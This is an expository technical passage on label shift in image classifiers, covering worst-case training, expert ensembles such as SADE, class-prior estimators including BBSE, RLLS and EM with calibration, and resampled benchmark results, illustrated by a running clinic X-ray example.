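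The comparison depends on accuracy being the right measure. The clinic's model was trained on equal priors, so keeping the training priors is the same as assuming equal priors. At 10% prevalence, doing so is 9 percentage points less accurate than calling back nobody, but its errors do much less harm.

Balancing also cannot make up for a lack of rare-class images. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) proves a lower bound on the worst-case excess error under label shift for two classes. The bound shrinks as 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of images in the rarer class, so halving it would take eight times as many rare-class images. It does not depend on the number of images in the more common class, which makes undersampling, which discards surplus images from that class, less wasteful than it sounds.

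### Guarding against the worst case

A more cautious developer can choose the classifier whose error is smallest under the least favourable priors:

minimise over f: max over q of Σₖ q(k) Rₖ(f)

Here Rₖ(f) is the error rate of classifier f on class k. The sum is an average of the class error rates, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when every image belongs to that class. If any priors are possible, the rule therefore minimises the error rate on the worst class. As long as label shift holds, the overall error rate will never be higher than this worst-class rate.

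The clinic's classifier is wrong on 10% of diseased images and 20% of healthy ones, so its worst-case error rate across all prevalences is 20%. Suppose raising the cut-off would make both error rates 16%. Accuracy would then be 84% at every prevalence. In exchange, accuracy at the original prevalence of 50% would fall from 85% to 84%.

The rule can lose much more accuracy when there are many classes. If two of 1,000 species are nearly impossible to tell apart, it may sacrifice accuracy on the others for a small gain on those two. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) warns that the worst case may be "overly pessimistic", although its method outperformed the alternatives on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 when an adversary chose the priors.

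Restricting the range of priors makes the rule less pessimistic, but the result then depends on the range chosen. If the clinic could rule out a prevalence above 15%, declaring everyone healthy would have a worst-case error of 15%, which is lower than 16%, but it would miss every case. A clinic that cares about missed cases should therefore use costs in the formula instead of error rates.

A model can also train for many priors without concentrating on the worst. Reuss, Gikalo and Körner (2026) do this in *DirPA* for classifying crops from satellite data, where the training sets contain similar numbers of each crop but a few crops cover most of the land. During training, they repeatedly draw random class priors and adjust the network's scores to match, so that it needs no correction later. They report improvements across several European countries, with larger gains where crop frequencies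 were more unequal, but they did not compare the method with corrections made at test time. An earlier version raised overall accuracy but did worse on measures that give every class equal weight.

Since the right answer to an image changes with the priors under label shift, any single fixed classifier can only be a compromise.

### Several experts

The last approach avoids the compromise by training several classifiers for different priors and deciding how to combine them after seeing unlabelled target images. It is usually called **test-agnostic long-tailed recognition**, and Zhang and colleagues introduced it with their SADE method.

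SADE has three "experts", which are separate final parts of one network. Each expert in effect has the prior correction built in for a different q(y). The forward expert trains with the ordinary loss and so learns the training priors. The uniform expert trains with balanced softmax, which adds log p(y) to the expert's score for each class during training and fits the sum to the labels. Because the added term accounts for the training priors, the expert's own scores suit equal priors. The backward expert's loss adds a further term, so that its scores suit data in which the rare classes are common and the common ones rare.

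At test time, SADE makes two randomly altered copies of each target image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It then chooses weights for the three experts, adding up to 1, that make the combined predictions on the two copies agree most. This relies on each expert's predictions being more stable for the classes it favours. On ImageNet-LT, the similarity between the forward expert's two predictions was 0.60 for common classes and 0.43 for rare ones, while for the backward expert it was 0.52 and 0.58. If the target contains mostly classes that were rare in training, agreement is highest when the backward expert has the most weight.

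The weights followed the priors. The forward expert's weight was 0.52 when the target's class frequencies were in the same order as the training set's, with a 50 to 1 imbalance, and 0.17 when the order was reversed. Zhang and colleagues also prove a relation between agreement and how informative the predictions are about the true classes. But agreement also increases with confidence, and the theorem does not bound the error for a given set of priors.

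In the table, SADE beats even the method that uses the true priors, although SADE has to guess them. Much of the advantage comes from averaging three experts. With equal weights, the experts reached 49.8% on the most reversed test set, slightly above the 49.2% of the single model with the true priors. Choosing the weights added 3.3 points there and nothing when the classes were equally common.

SADE trains its experts for three fixed sets of class priors. *DirMixE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains each expert on a range of priors around one of those sets. Its training objective adds a penalty when the loss under some priors is higher than average, so it falls between minimizing the average loss and minimizing the worst-case loss. At test time, *DirMixE* weights the experts using SADE's procedure.

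Yang and colleagues also tested the approach on a much stronger starting point, CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. On ImageNet-LT, they compared their best version with an equal-prior method that fine-tunes the same network. Averaged over three test sets of each kind, the experts scored 83.4% against 80.1% when the target resembled the training set, and 77.6% against 73.7% when the order of class frequencies was reversed. On balanced targets they scored 76.6% against 77.1%, so preparing for other priors lowered the score by about half a point. Over all nine test sets the experts led by 2.2 points. Their lead over logit adjustment had been 11 points with networks trained from scratch, which suggests that a better pretrained network now provides much of the improvement that once came from using experts.

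Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VICAL*, tested how far apart the experts' assumed priors should be by training groups of three experts on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 49.9% both when all three assumed equal priors and when their priors differed most. Penalising experts for agreeing, another common technique, made the group worse. Training all the experts for equal priors and making their predictions more stable raised accuracy to 52.3%. All the test sets were balanced, and SADE's choice of weights had also added nothing in that case. Experts with different priors appear unnecessary for someone confident that the target is balanced.

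The weighting is also rather crude. Three weights can move the classifier between priors where common classes stay common and priors where rare classes become common, but real priors can change in other ways. For example, a wildlife classifier may be deployed where one species that was common in the training data and one that was rare are both abundant, and all others are absent. *CLEAR* (2026) argues that a single weight per expert is too restrictive and gives each expert a separate weight for each class.

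SADE has since been extended to new settings. *Simultaneous Long-tailed Recognition and Multi-modal Fusion for Highly Imbalanced Multi-modal Data* (2026) applies it to data that combine several types of input, where the weights again followed the target priors. The paper reports improvements of up to 15%, the largest when the class order was reversed. *GTAFL* (2026) deals with medical images held by institutions that train a model jointly without pooling their data. Some institutions may lack the computing power to train several experts, and some may have no images of certain classes. *GTAFL* therefore has them train one ordinary model and creates the experts on a central server.

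SADE produces weights for its three experts, not an estimate of class prevalence, so a clinic could not use them to plan beds or set a cost-based threshold. An explicit estimate of the priors would serve both purposes, but a bad estimate can do more harm than none. When Zhang and colleagues estimated the priors with BBSE and used them to correct the three experts' combined output, accuracy on the most reversed test set fell from 49.8% to 36.8%.

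## Estimating unknown class priors from unlabelled images

The simplest way to estimate how common each class has become is to count the classifier's predictions. The clinic's classifier flags 27% of the new images, so counting gives a prevalence of 27%, but if label shift holds, the true prevalence is 10%.

Counting the patients a classifier flags gives a systematically biased estimate of prevalence. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20% flags a share of 0.2 + 0.7π at prevalence π. This share equals the prevalence only when two thirds of patients are ill, and is too high at lower prevalences and too low at higher ones. Counting also understates change, since the flagged share falls by only 7 percentage points when prevalence falls by 10.

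Averaging the classifier's probabilities gives 30%, which is no better, because each probability already contains the old prevalence of 50%.

Both errors follow a known rule, so we can work backwards from the observed figure to the true one. The methods below all do this in some form. They assume label shift and need the conditions given earlier for a unique answer.

### Black Box Shift Estimation

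Write ŷ for the class that the classifier predicts. Lipton and colleagues start from the fact that lets sensitivity and specificity carry over to the target, which is that label shift leaves the distribution of predictions within each class unchanged:

q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y)

Adding up over the true classes gives the share of target images that receive each prediction:

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

The left-hand side comes from running the classifier on the target images. The rates p(ŷ|y) come from labelled source images held out of training, because a network is usually more accurate on its training images than on new ones. Only the priors q(y) are unknown, and there is one equation for each class.

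Take a classifier with three classes and these rates:

| | Truly A | Truly B | Truly C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Predicted B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Predicted C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

On the target images it predicts A for 17%, B for 37% and C for 46%. Let a, b and c be the true shares. The first row gives

0.8a + 0.1b + 0.1c = 0.17

Since a, b and c add up to 1, the left-hand side equals 0.1 + 0.7a, so a is 0.10. The third row gives 0.1 + 0.6c = 0.46, so c is 0.60. That leaves 0.30 for b, which also satisfies the second row. The true shares are therefore 10%, 30% and 60%, and counting predictions would have understated class C's share by 14 percentage points.

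With more classes, multiplying the predicted shares by the inverse of the confusion matrix solves the equations. Lipton and colleagues' Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE) uses a matrix of joint shares, p(ŷ, y), instead of rates within each class, so the solution is the importance weight of each class, w(y) = q(y)/p(y). In the clinic, the weights are 0.2 for "diseased" and 1.8 for "healthy".

The method is called "black box" because it requires little of the classifier, which can be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated as long as its confusion matrix is invertible. A classifier that flagged 10% of diseased images and 80% of healthy ones would be useless for diagnosis, but BBSE would work just as well with it as with the clinic's classifier. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966.

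A "soft" variant replaces predicted classes with predicted probabilities. Each column of the matrix holds the average output for images of one true class, and the average output on the target replaces the predicted shares. This helps when a rare class never gets the highest probability. The ordinary matrix then has a row of zeros and therefore no inverse, but the average probabilities may still distinguish the rare class from the others.

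The same equations can be used to test whether the priors have changed. If label shift holds and the matrix is invertible, the class priors change if and only if the distribution of predictions changes. The clinic can therefore compare its old and new flagged shares with a standard statistical test, without comparing whole images. A significant difference shows a change in the priors only if label shift holds, because a new X-ray machine could also change the flagged share.

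### How large the error can be

In the clinic, BBSE amounts to

π = (f − 0.2) / 0.7

where f is the flagged share. With 1,000 target images, f has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7 turns this into 2.0 points of prevalence. A weaker classifier, which flagged 60% of diseased images and 50% of healthy ones, would require dividing by 0.1, and the standard error would be about 16 points.

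The rates in the confusion matrix are also estimated from a sample. If the developers measured the false alarm rate on 100 healthy images, the rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which adds an error of about 5 points to the estimated prevalence. Collecting more target images would not reduce this part of the error.

Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound, which holds with high probability once there are enough labelled images:

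‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + K log m / m)

The left-hand side is the squared error of the estimated weights, summed over the classes. On the right, n is the number of labelled source images used to estimate the confusion matrix, m is the number of unlabelled target images, K is the number of classes and C is a constant.

The two sample sizes appear in separate terms, so a huge target sample cannot make up for a small labelled one. Ignoring the slowly growing logarithms, halving the error takes four times as many labelled and target images. The labelled term also contains ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, which is large when the priors have changed a lot. If a class has become ten times as common, any error in its column of the confusion matrix has ten times the effect. The target term grows with the number of classes, because there are more predicted shares to measure.

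The remaining quantity, σ, is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of joint shares and reflects how well the classifier tells the classes apart. It is 0.35 for the clinic's classifier and 0.05 for the weaker one. Because the bound divides by σ², the weaker classifier's squared error could be 49 times as large. If a classifier cannot distinguish two classes at all, σ is zero and the method fails.

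For a perfect classifier, σ equals the source prior of the rarest class, so it is small when there are many classes. With 1,000 equally common classes it is 0.001, which makes the bound on the error in the ratios q(y)/p(y) very loose. To bound the error in the priors themselves, Lipton and colleagues multiply that bound by the square of the largest source prior and add a smaller term. When classes are equally common, this multiplication cancels the effect of the small σ.

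The bound is useful for comparing situations but far too loose to use as a margin of error. With 10,000 images of each kind, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 1.8 on the error in the clinic's weights, which are only 0.2 and 1.8. By direct calculation, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about one percentage point.

### Impossible and unstable estimates

Sampling error can produce estimated priors below zero or above one. In the three-class example, the classifier mislabels 10% of the images in classes B and C as A, so on average it predicts A for at least 10% of images whatever the true mix. If class A is absent from the target, a sample of 100 images will have fewer than ten predictions of A almost half the time, and BBSE will then estimate a negative prior for A.

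The usual remedy is to set negative values to zero. Sipka and colleagues, who found negative estimates to be common in practice, instead replace the matrix inversion with a search for the priors that make the observed prediction counts most probable, among all priors that are non-negative and add up to 1. This works even if the matrix has no inverse, although several sets of priors may then fit equally well. The same paper offers a version for users who expect most classes to be present, which favours priors spread over many classes.

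Regularized Learning under Label Shifts (RLLS), which Azizzadenesheli and colleagues introduced in 2019, deals with instability in another way. As Garg and colleagues describe it, RLLS adds a penalty for weights that are far from 1, the value that means "no change". In outline, it chooses the weights that minimise

‖C w − q(ŷ)‖ + λ ‖w − 1‖

where C is now the matrix of joint shares. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

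Suppose that the weaker classifier flags 52% of 1,000 target images, compared with 55% in the source. BBSE would give a prevalence of 20%, down from 50% in the source, although a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. RLLS would give an estimate closer to 50%. But RLLS also pulls the estimate towards the source priors when a large change is real, and someone has to choose λ without target labels to check it against.

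### Maximum likelihood and the EM algorithm

Maximum Likelihood Label Shift (MLLS) looks for the priors under which the target images would be most probable. The probability of an image is Σₖ q(k) p(x|k), which seems to require a model of what each class looks like. Bayes' rule avoids this, because p(x|k) equals p(k|x) p(x) / p(k), and p(x) does not depend on the new priors. It is therefore enough to maximise

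Σᵢ log Σₖ q(k) p(k|xᵢ) / p(k)

where i runs over the target images. This needs only the classifier's probabilities and the source priors.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm for this in 2002. It works as follows:

1. Start with the source priors as the first estimate of the target priors.
2. Correct every image's posterior for the current estimate, using the formula from the previous section.
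3. Average the corrected posteriors over all target images. The averages are the new estimate of the priors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In symbols, with s counting the rounds and m target images, steps 2 and 3 are

qₛ(k|xᵢ) = [qₛ(k)/p(k)] p(k|xᵢ) / Σⱼ [qₛ(j)/p(j)] p(j|xᵢ)

qₛ₊₁(k) = (1/m) Σᵢ qₛ(k|xᵢ)

For the clinic, where 27% of the new images have a flag, the algorithm proceeds like this:

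| Round | Current prevalence | Risk if flagged | Risk if cleared | New prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 82% | 11% | 0.302 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 66% | 5% | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 55% | 3% | 0.174 |
| 4 | 0.174 | 49% | 3% | 0.150 |
| Limit | 0.100 | 33% | 1% | 0.100 |

The first update gives 30%, the same estimate the clinic would get by assuming covariate shift. In the first round the current priors equal the source priors, so the correction changes nothing and the algorithm averages the old posteriors, which is how one estimates prevalence under covariate shift. The later rounds bring in the label shift assumption. Stopping after a few rounds gives a figure between the covariate shift and label shift estimates, and neither assumption supports it. In the clinic the estimate is still 11% after nine rounds, and it needs about 18 to come within a tenth of a percentage point of the limit.

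Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that EM, which improves its estimate step by step, cannot get stuck on a minor peak here. Each image contributes the logarithm of a weighted sum of the priors to the log-likelihood. This logarithm is concave, meaning that its graph never curves upwards, and a sum of concave functions is also concave. A concave function has no minor peaks, so EM reaches the highest value, as would any standard optimisation routine.

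More than one set of class priors can maximise the likelihood if the distributions of the classifier's outputs for each class are linearly dependent, and the estimate EM reaches then depends on its starting values.

If the clinic has only the flags, the likelihood is highest where 0.2 + 0.7π equals 0.27, so MLLS and BBSE give the same estimate. They differ when the classifier outputs finer probabilities, which give MLLS more information but also more sources of error.

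### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

BBSE measures how the classifier behaves on labelled images, so it does not need the reported probabilities to be correct, whereas MLLS assumes that they are correct.

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of healthy images and 80% of diseased images, with the two classes equally common, but always reports 95% confidence. If disease prevalence falls to 10%, the classifier flags 26% of images as diseased (8% correctly and 18% wrongly). BBSE uses the classifier's measured error rates and correctly estimates prevalence at 10%. MLLS uses the reported confidence, which in effect means that only 5% of healthy images should be flagged. It therefore counts most of the flagged images as diseased and estimates prevalence at 23%. Adding more target images would not correct this error.

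Garg and colleagues analyse a two-class case of this kind and find that the error is proportional to both the size of the shift and the miscalibration. In the example, MLLS recovers only two thirds of the change in prevalence. If prevalence had stayed at 50%, the overconfidence would not have harmed the estimate.

**Temperature scaling** is a common way to correct overconfidence. A network computes a score zᵢ for each class i and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number T before the conversion, with T chosen to fit labelled images that the network did not train on. A T above 1 makes every prediction less confident. This would fix the classifier in the example, but not a network that consistently favours certain classes.

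Suppose that the clinic's network doubles the odds of disease for every image. It outputs 90% for flagged images, where the correct figure is 82%, and 20% for cleared ones, where the correct figure is 11%. No single temperature can correct both errors, because the flagged images need a T of 1.46 to make them less confident, while the cleared images need a T of 0.67 to make them more confident.

Alexandari and colleagues add a separate bias term for each class:

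p(i|x) = exp(zᵢ/T + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T + bⱼ)

Alexandari and colleagues call this bias-corrected temperature scaling. In the clinic, leaving T at 1 and lowering the score for "diseased" by log 2 halves the odds again and corrects both groups. When T and the bias terms fit the labelled images as well as possible, the average predicted probability of each class equals that class's share of those images. Temperature scaling alone does not guarantee this, and they found that it left much larger gaps between average predictions and class shares on CIFAR-10.

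They also tried vector scaling, which multiplies each class's score by its own factor. It had little systematic bias with bias terms and much more without them, so the improvement seems to come from the bias terms. Earlier researchers had slightly preferred plain temperature scaling, but they judged calibration only by the confidence in the predicted class, whereas MLLS uses the probabilities of all the classes.

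Alexandari and colleagues recommend setting the source priors in the EM formula to the network's average prediction on held-out source images, rather than to the more obvious choice, the share of each class among the labelled images. They prove that, when there is no shift and plenty of data, EM returns the source priors only if the user sets them in this way. Suppose nothing has changed since training for the network that doubles the odds, so 55% of images still have a flag and half of the patients are still ill. If the source priors are the class shares, EM converges to a prevalence of 68%. The network's average prediction is 58.5%, and EM returns the same figure when that is the source prior. The true prevalence is 50%, but the ratio of the two figures is 1, so the correction rightly leaves the predictions unchanged.

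With the bias terms included, the two ways of setting the source priors give nearly the same values. Using the average prediction mainly guards against imperfect calibration.

### What BBSE and MLLS have in common

BBSE and MLLS look like quite different methods, but Garg and colleagues show that both follow the same two steps. The first is to choose a summary z of each image. Label shift survives any such simplification, so

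q(z) = Σₖ w(k) p(z, k)

The second step is to find weights that make the two sides match. BBSE uses the predicted class as the summary and solves the equations directly. MLLS uses the whole list of predicted probabilities and finds the closest match by maximum likelihood.

MLLS is consistent, meaning that its estimate converges to the truth as the target sample grows, under two conditions. The first is **canonical calibration**, which requires that among all source images given the same list of probabilities, the classes occur in exactly those proportions. Garg and colleagues show that the weaker requirement of calibrating each class separately is not enough. The second condition is that the soft confusion matrix is invertible, which is similar to what BBSE requires. Calibration alone is not enough because a classifier that gave every image the source priors would be perfectly calibrated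 but provide no information about the target priors.

A classifier can meet these conditions without outputting the true posterior of each image. The clinic's flag is a crude summary of an X-ray, but its probabilities of 82% and 11% are calibrated, which is sufficient.

Garg and colleagues then split the error of MLLS into two parts:

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ (1/σ) · (A/√m + B · ε)

Here ε is the calibration error on the source, A and B are constants, and σ is again an eigenvalue that is small when the classifier's outputs separate the classes poorly. The first part is sampling error, which falls as the number m of target images grows. The second is miscalibration, which does not depend on m. Some of the miscalibration remains because the calibration method is too simple, and the rest comes from fitting that method to a limited number of labelled images. So a hospital with a million unlabelled scans may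 gain more from a few thousand extra source labels than from another million scans.

This analysis also explains why MLLS, once calibrated, usually beats BBSE in benchmark tests. To test whether the likelihood was responsible, Garg and colleagues ran maximum likelihood on predicted classes only, using the confusion matrix to turn each prediction into calibrated probabilities. It performed about as well as BBSE. The advantage of MLLS therefore comes from using the classifier's predicted probabilities, whereas BBSE treats a low-confidence prediction and a high-confidence one the same if the predicted class is the same.

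The clinic example shows how much precision this can lose. Suppose the clinic's flags come in two grades. Of the diseased images, 54% get an "obvious" flag, 36% a "doubtful" flag and 10% no flag. For healthy images the figures are 1%, 19% and 80%. With 1,000 target images and a prevalence of 10%, the prevalence estimate has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points if it ignores the grades and 1.4 if it uses them. Without the grades, the clinic would need more than twice as many images for the same precision. The obvious flags are especially informative at low prevalence because healthy images rarely get them.

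Garg and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data, where grouping the true probabilities into more bins reduced the error. They knew the true probabilities in the simulation, but in practice the developer has to estimate the correct probability for each bin from a limited number of labelled images, so very fine bins would make the calibration worse.

The two methods use different summaries, so a clinic can run both and compare the estimates. If label shift holds and calibration is good, the estimates should differ only by sampling error. A larger gap means that calibration is poor or the images within a class have changed. Close agreement is weaker evidence that these conditions hold, because a new disease in the target that looked exactly like the old one, for example, would make both estimates wrong.

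### Outliers and contaminated data

Real target data usually contain some images that belong to no known class, such as corrupted files. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves a bound on the error of MLLS that allows for them. The bound is non-asymptotic, meaning that it holds for a finite number of images and not only in the limit. If the classifier's posteriors are correct and a share λ of the target images comes from some other distribution, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ)

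C · ‖q̂ − q‖₁² ≤ λ + (K log(m/K) + ξ) / m

The left-hand side contains the total absolute error of the estimated priors, and q is the vector of class shares among the uncontaminated images. C is a constant that depends on how well separated the classes are.

Only the amount of contamination appears in the bound, so it doesn't matter what the foreign images look like or how confidently the classifier misjudges them. If 2% of the clinic's images were corrupted and the classifier flagged every one, the estimated prevalence would rise from 10% to about 12%. The earlier example, in which a new disease tripled the estimate, is consistent with the theorem because a fifth of those patients had the new disease, and the bound allows a large error for that much contamination.

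Contamination matters more as the sample grows. With two classes and 1,000 images, the sampling term is about 0.012 (leaving out ξ), so a few foreign images in a thousand hardly change the bound. With 10,000 images the term is below 0.002, and the same proportion of foreign images becomes the main source of error.

Lecestre also examines calibration. Calibrating each class separately removes one of an uncalibrated classifier's error terms, but does not appear to be enough for consistency. With canonical calibration, the error shrinks at the same rate as if the true posteriors were known, although the constant may be worse.

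Saerens and colleagues concluded from simulations that EM was more robust than inverting the confusion matrix, and Lecestre presents the theorem as support for that view. The theorem shows that MLLS is robust to small amounts of contamination, but it gives no bound for BBSE, so it does not prove that BBSE is less robust. One of the constants in the proof is 2.1 million, so this bound too indicates how the error scales but cannot provide a margin of error for a few thousand images.

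### Class-probability matching and other estimators

*Class Probability Matching with Calibrated Networks for Label Shift Adaptation* (Wen, Betken and Hang, 2024) reweights the target images until they reproduce the source priors. This **class-probability matching** reverses the direction of BBSE, which reweights the source classes until they reproduce the target predictions.

It relies on the fact that, under label shift, the class weights also determine how much more or less common each image has become:

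p(x) / q(x) = 1 / Σₖ w(k) p(k|x)

Weighting the target images by this ratio makes them resemble the source. The average posterior over the weighted images must then equal the source prior, so for each class y

p(y) = average over target images of [ p(y|x) / Σₖ w(k) p(k|x) ]

With the correct weights of 0.2 and 1.8, each flagged target image in the clinic counts about 2.04 times and each cleared one about 0.62 times. This restores the old mix of 55% flagged and 45% cleared, and the average posterior is 50%, as it should be. Weights of 1 and 1 would give an average of 30%, so they must be wrong.

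Wen and colleagues calibrate the network with bias-corrected temperature scaling, then set up one equation per class and search for the weights that minimise the squared differences between the two sides. The method is fast because it has only one equation per class. Older methods that match the distributions of the images themselves are much slower, and one had produced no result after 10,000 seconds. Wen and colleagues also prove an error bound that, like the one from Garg and colleagues, combines sampling error with the error of the network's probabilities.

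They report smaller errors than EM on three image benchmarks. However, the equations above are also the conditions for the maximum of the likelihood, so any non-negative weights that satisfy them exactly are the MLLS solution for the same probabilities and source priors. The two methods can differ only when no exact solution exists or when they define the source priors differently. Sampling error makes an exact solution less likely when many classes are missing from the target, and in the CIFAR-100 tests only ten of the 100 classes were present.

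Statisticians have also asked how precise an estimator can be. Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, considers a large family of methods that includes confusion-matrix and maximum likelihood estimators, and proves that a new member, SELSE, has the smallest possible variance in large samples. In experiments, its advantage was greatest when target images far outnumbered labelled source images, as they usually do after deployment. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, seek similarly precise estimates of other properties of the target population, such as the average of a measurement. They start with a guess at the ratio q(y)/p(y) and apply one procedure repeatedly, first to get a consistent estimate of the ratio and then an efficient one.

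In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) propose LEIP, a method that tries to avoid the need for full calibration. LEIP first counts the predicted classes of the images on which the classifier is most confident. It then goes through the remaining images from most to least confident, correcting each posterior with the class shares counted so far and adding the most likely class to the count. Finally, it corrects the posteriors of all the images with the resulting shares and counts the classes again. LEIP needs only the most likely class to be right after each correction. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere report that it beat EM on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, under several kinds of calibration.

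LEIP also assumes that the classifier is accurate and confident on most images. In the clinic example, all flagged patients have the same probability of disease, so the final pass must count all of them as ill or none of them. The estimate would be 27% or 0%, and could never be 10%. Counting the most likely class is a good approximation when few images are in doubt, but otherwise brings back the problem these methods are meant to solve.

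## Experiments that change only the class priors

Checking an estimate of the class priors requires knowing the true priors, but images from deployment rarely have labels. Researchers therefore compare estimators on labelled test sets, which they resample to class priors they choose. They give the estimator only the images, then use the labels to measure its error.

### How the benchmarks work

An experimenter trains a classifier and holds out some labelled source images to calibrate it and estimate its confusion matrix. The experimenter then chooses target priors, usually at random, and draws test images from each class in those proportions. The images of each class come from the same pool as before, so label shift holds by construction.

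The random priors usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A smaller value of its parameter α tends to make the numbers more uneven. In a ten-class example from Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the LEIP estimator, α = 0.1 gave one class 44% of the images and left six classes with less than 1% each. With α = 10, every class had between 6% and 13%. In the simpler "tweak-one" shift, the experimenter fixes the share of one class and divides the rest equally among the others.

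Most papers report the mean squared error of the weights q(y)/p(y) across classes. With ten equally common source classes, an error of 0.03 in one weight corresponds to an error of 0.3 percentage points in that class's prevalence. Many papers also report how much correcting the classifier with the estimated priors changes its accuracy.

These experiments can rank estimators and show how many images each one needs, but only for cases where label shift holds. They don't measure how often it holds in practice. If a hospital's new pneumonia patients arrive at a later stage of the disease, a test that drew every pneumonia image from the original pool is a poor guide to how accurate an estimator will be at that hospital.

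If a test set has 1,000 images of each class and one class must make up half of the sample, the sample can't exceed 2,000 images without repeats. Some experimenters allow repeats to get larger samples, but these contain less information than their size suggests. Zhang and colleagues avoid repeats for this reason.

### EM against the confusion matrix

In 2020, Alexandari and colleagues compared the EM algorithm with BBSE and its regularised version, RLLS, on three standard image sets and a set of retinal photographs. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained ten networks each and drew ten sets of target priors per network, for 100 experiments per setting. The retinal set had 3,514 images, graded from healthy to severe diabetic retinopathy, and 73% were healthy. They changed the healthy share to 50% or 90% and kept the relative proportions of the diseased grades the same.

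The table gives the median squared error in the weights at the largest sample size. "Calibrated" means bias-corrected temperature scaling, and RLLS uses predicted probabilities.

| Test | EM, uncalibrated | RLLS, uncalibrated | EM, calibrated | RLLS, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one class at 90% | 0.0032 | 0.0030 | 0.0003 | 0.0034 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
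| CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | 1.72 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Retina, 50% healthy | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Retina, 90% healthy | 0.057 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Calibration moved EM from behind RLLS to ahead of it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as the theory predicts. It made almost no difference on the retinal images at 50% healthy, where EM was already ahead. EM's advantage also depends on the size of the shift. At α = 10, the two methods tied on CIFAR-10, and RLLS was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100.

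Garg and colleagues found much the same on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and simulated data. The squared error of calibrated MLLS was 2 to 10 times lower than that of the confusion-matrix methods, with the largest differences under severe shifts.

Better estimates brought moderate gains in accuracy on CIFAR-10, where correcting with calibrated EM added 5.8 percentage points at α = 0.1, 2.1 at α = 1 and 0.8 at α = 10. On the retinal images it added 4.6 points at 50% healthy and 3.7 at 90%. On CIFAR-100 it added 24 points under the most severe shift and still added 21 under the mildest. Because this gain barely depends on the shift, it probably comes mostly from correcting something else, such as a tendency of those networks to favour certain classes.

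### Impossible priors and harmful corrections

Sipka and colleagues give an example of impossible priors. A classifier is right on 80% of the images in each of two classes but assigns every image in a small sample to the first class. Inverting the confusion matrix then gives priors of 133% and −33%. If the sample had five images, all from the first class, the classifier would assign all five to that class about a third of the time.

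Sipka and colleagues measured what such errors do to accuracy, and how much it helps to restrict the search to possible priors. In the table, "soft" marks the variant that uses average probabilities, and accuracy is in percent:

| Training → target | No correction | Plain inversion | Restricted | Restricted, soft | True priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, long-tailed → equal | 34.3 | 19.0 | 33.6 | 35.9 | 37.3 |
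| Places365, long-tailed → equal | 25.1 | 17.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed → equal | 31.7 | 21.4 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-100, equal → long-tailed | 63.8 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Places365, equal → long-tailed | 58.2 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 88.1 |

Plain inversion made results much worse whenever the training set was long-tailed, probably because the networks seldom predicted the rare classes and the matrix was nearly singular. The restriction prevented most of this loss, but made little difference when the training set was balanced.

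Long-tailed training also reversed the effect of calibration. Bias-corrected temperature scaling raised the accuracy of EM from 67.2% to 69.2% on CIFAR-100 with a balanced training set, but lowered it from 34.6% to 27.3% on long-tailed ImageNet, well below the accuracy with no correction. Sipka and colleagues suggest that the extra parameter for each class overfits to errors on the held-out images. The advice to use EM with this kind of calibration was based on networks trained on balanced or mildly unbalanced data, and it does not carry over to long-tailed training sets.

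The same paper includes an optional preference for evenly spread priors, which helps only when the target classes are balanced. It raised the best ImageNet result from 35.9% to 36.6% on a balanced target, but lowered accuracy on Places365 from 82.0% to 73.3% on a long-tailed target.

Sipka and colleagues also tried one task without resampling the images. A classifier for 10,000 plant species was right on 38.0% of a separate test set, and correcting with EM raised this to 41.4%. The test set had only 2,072 images, fewer than the number of species, so the estimated priors must have been very rough. Rough estimates can still help if they lower the probability of species absent from the test set.

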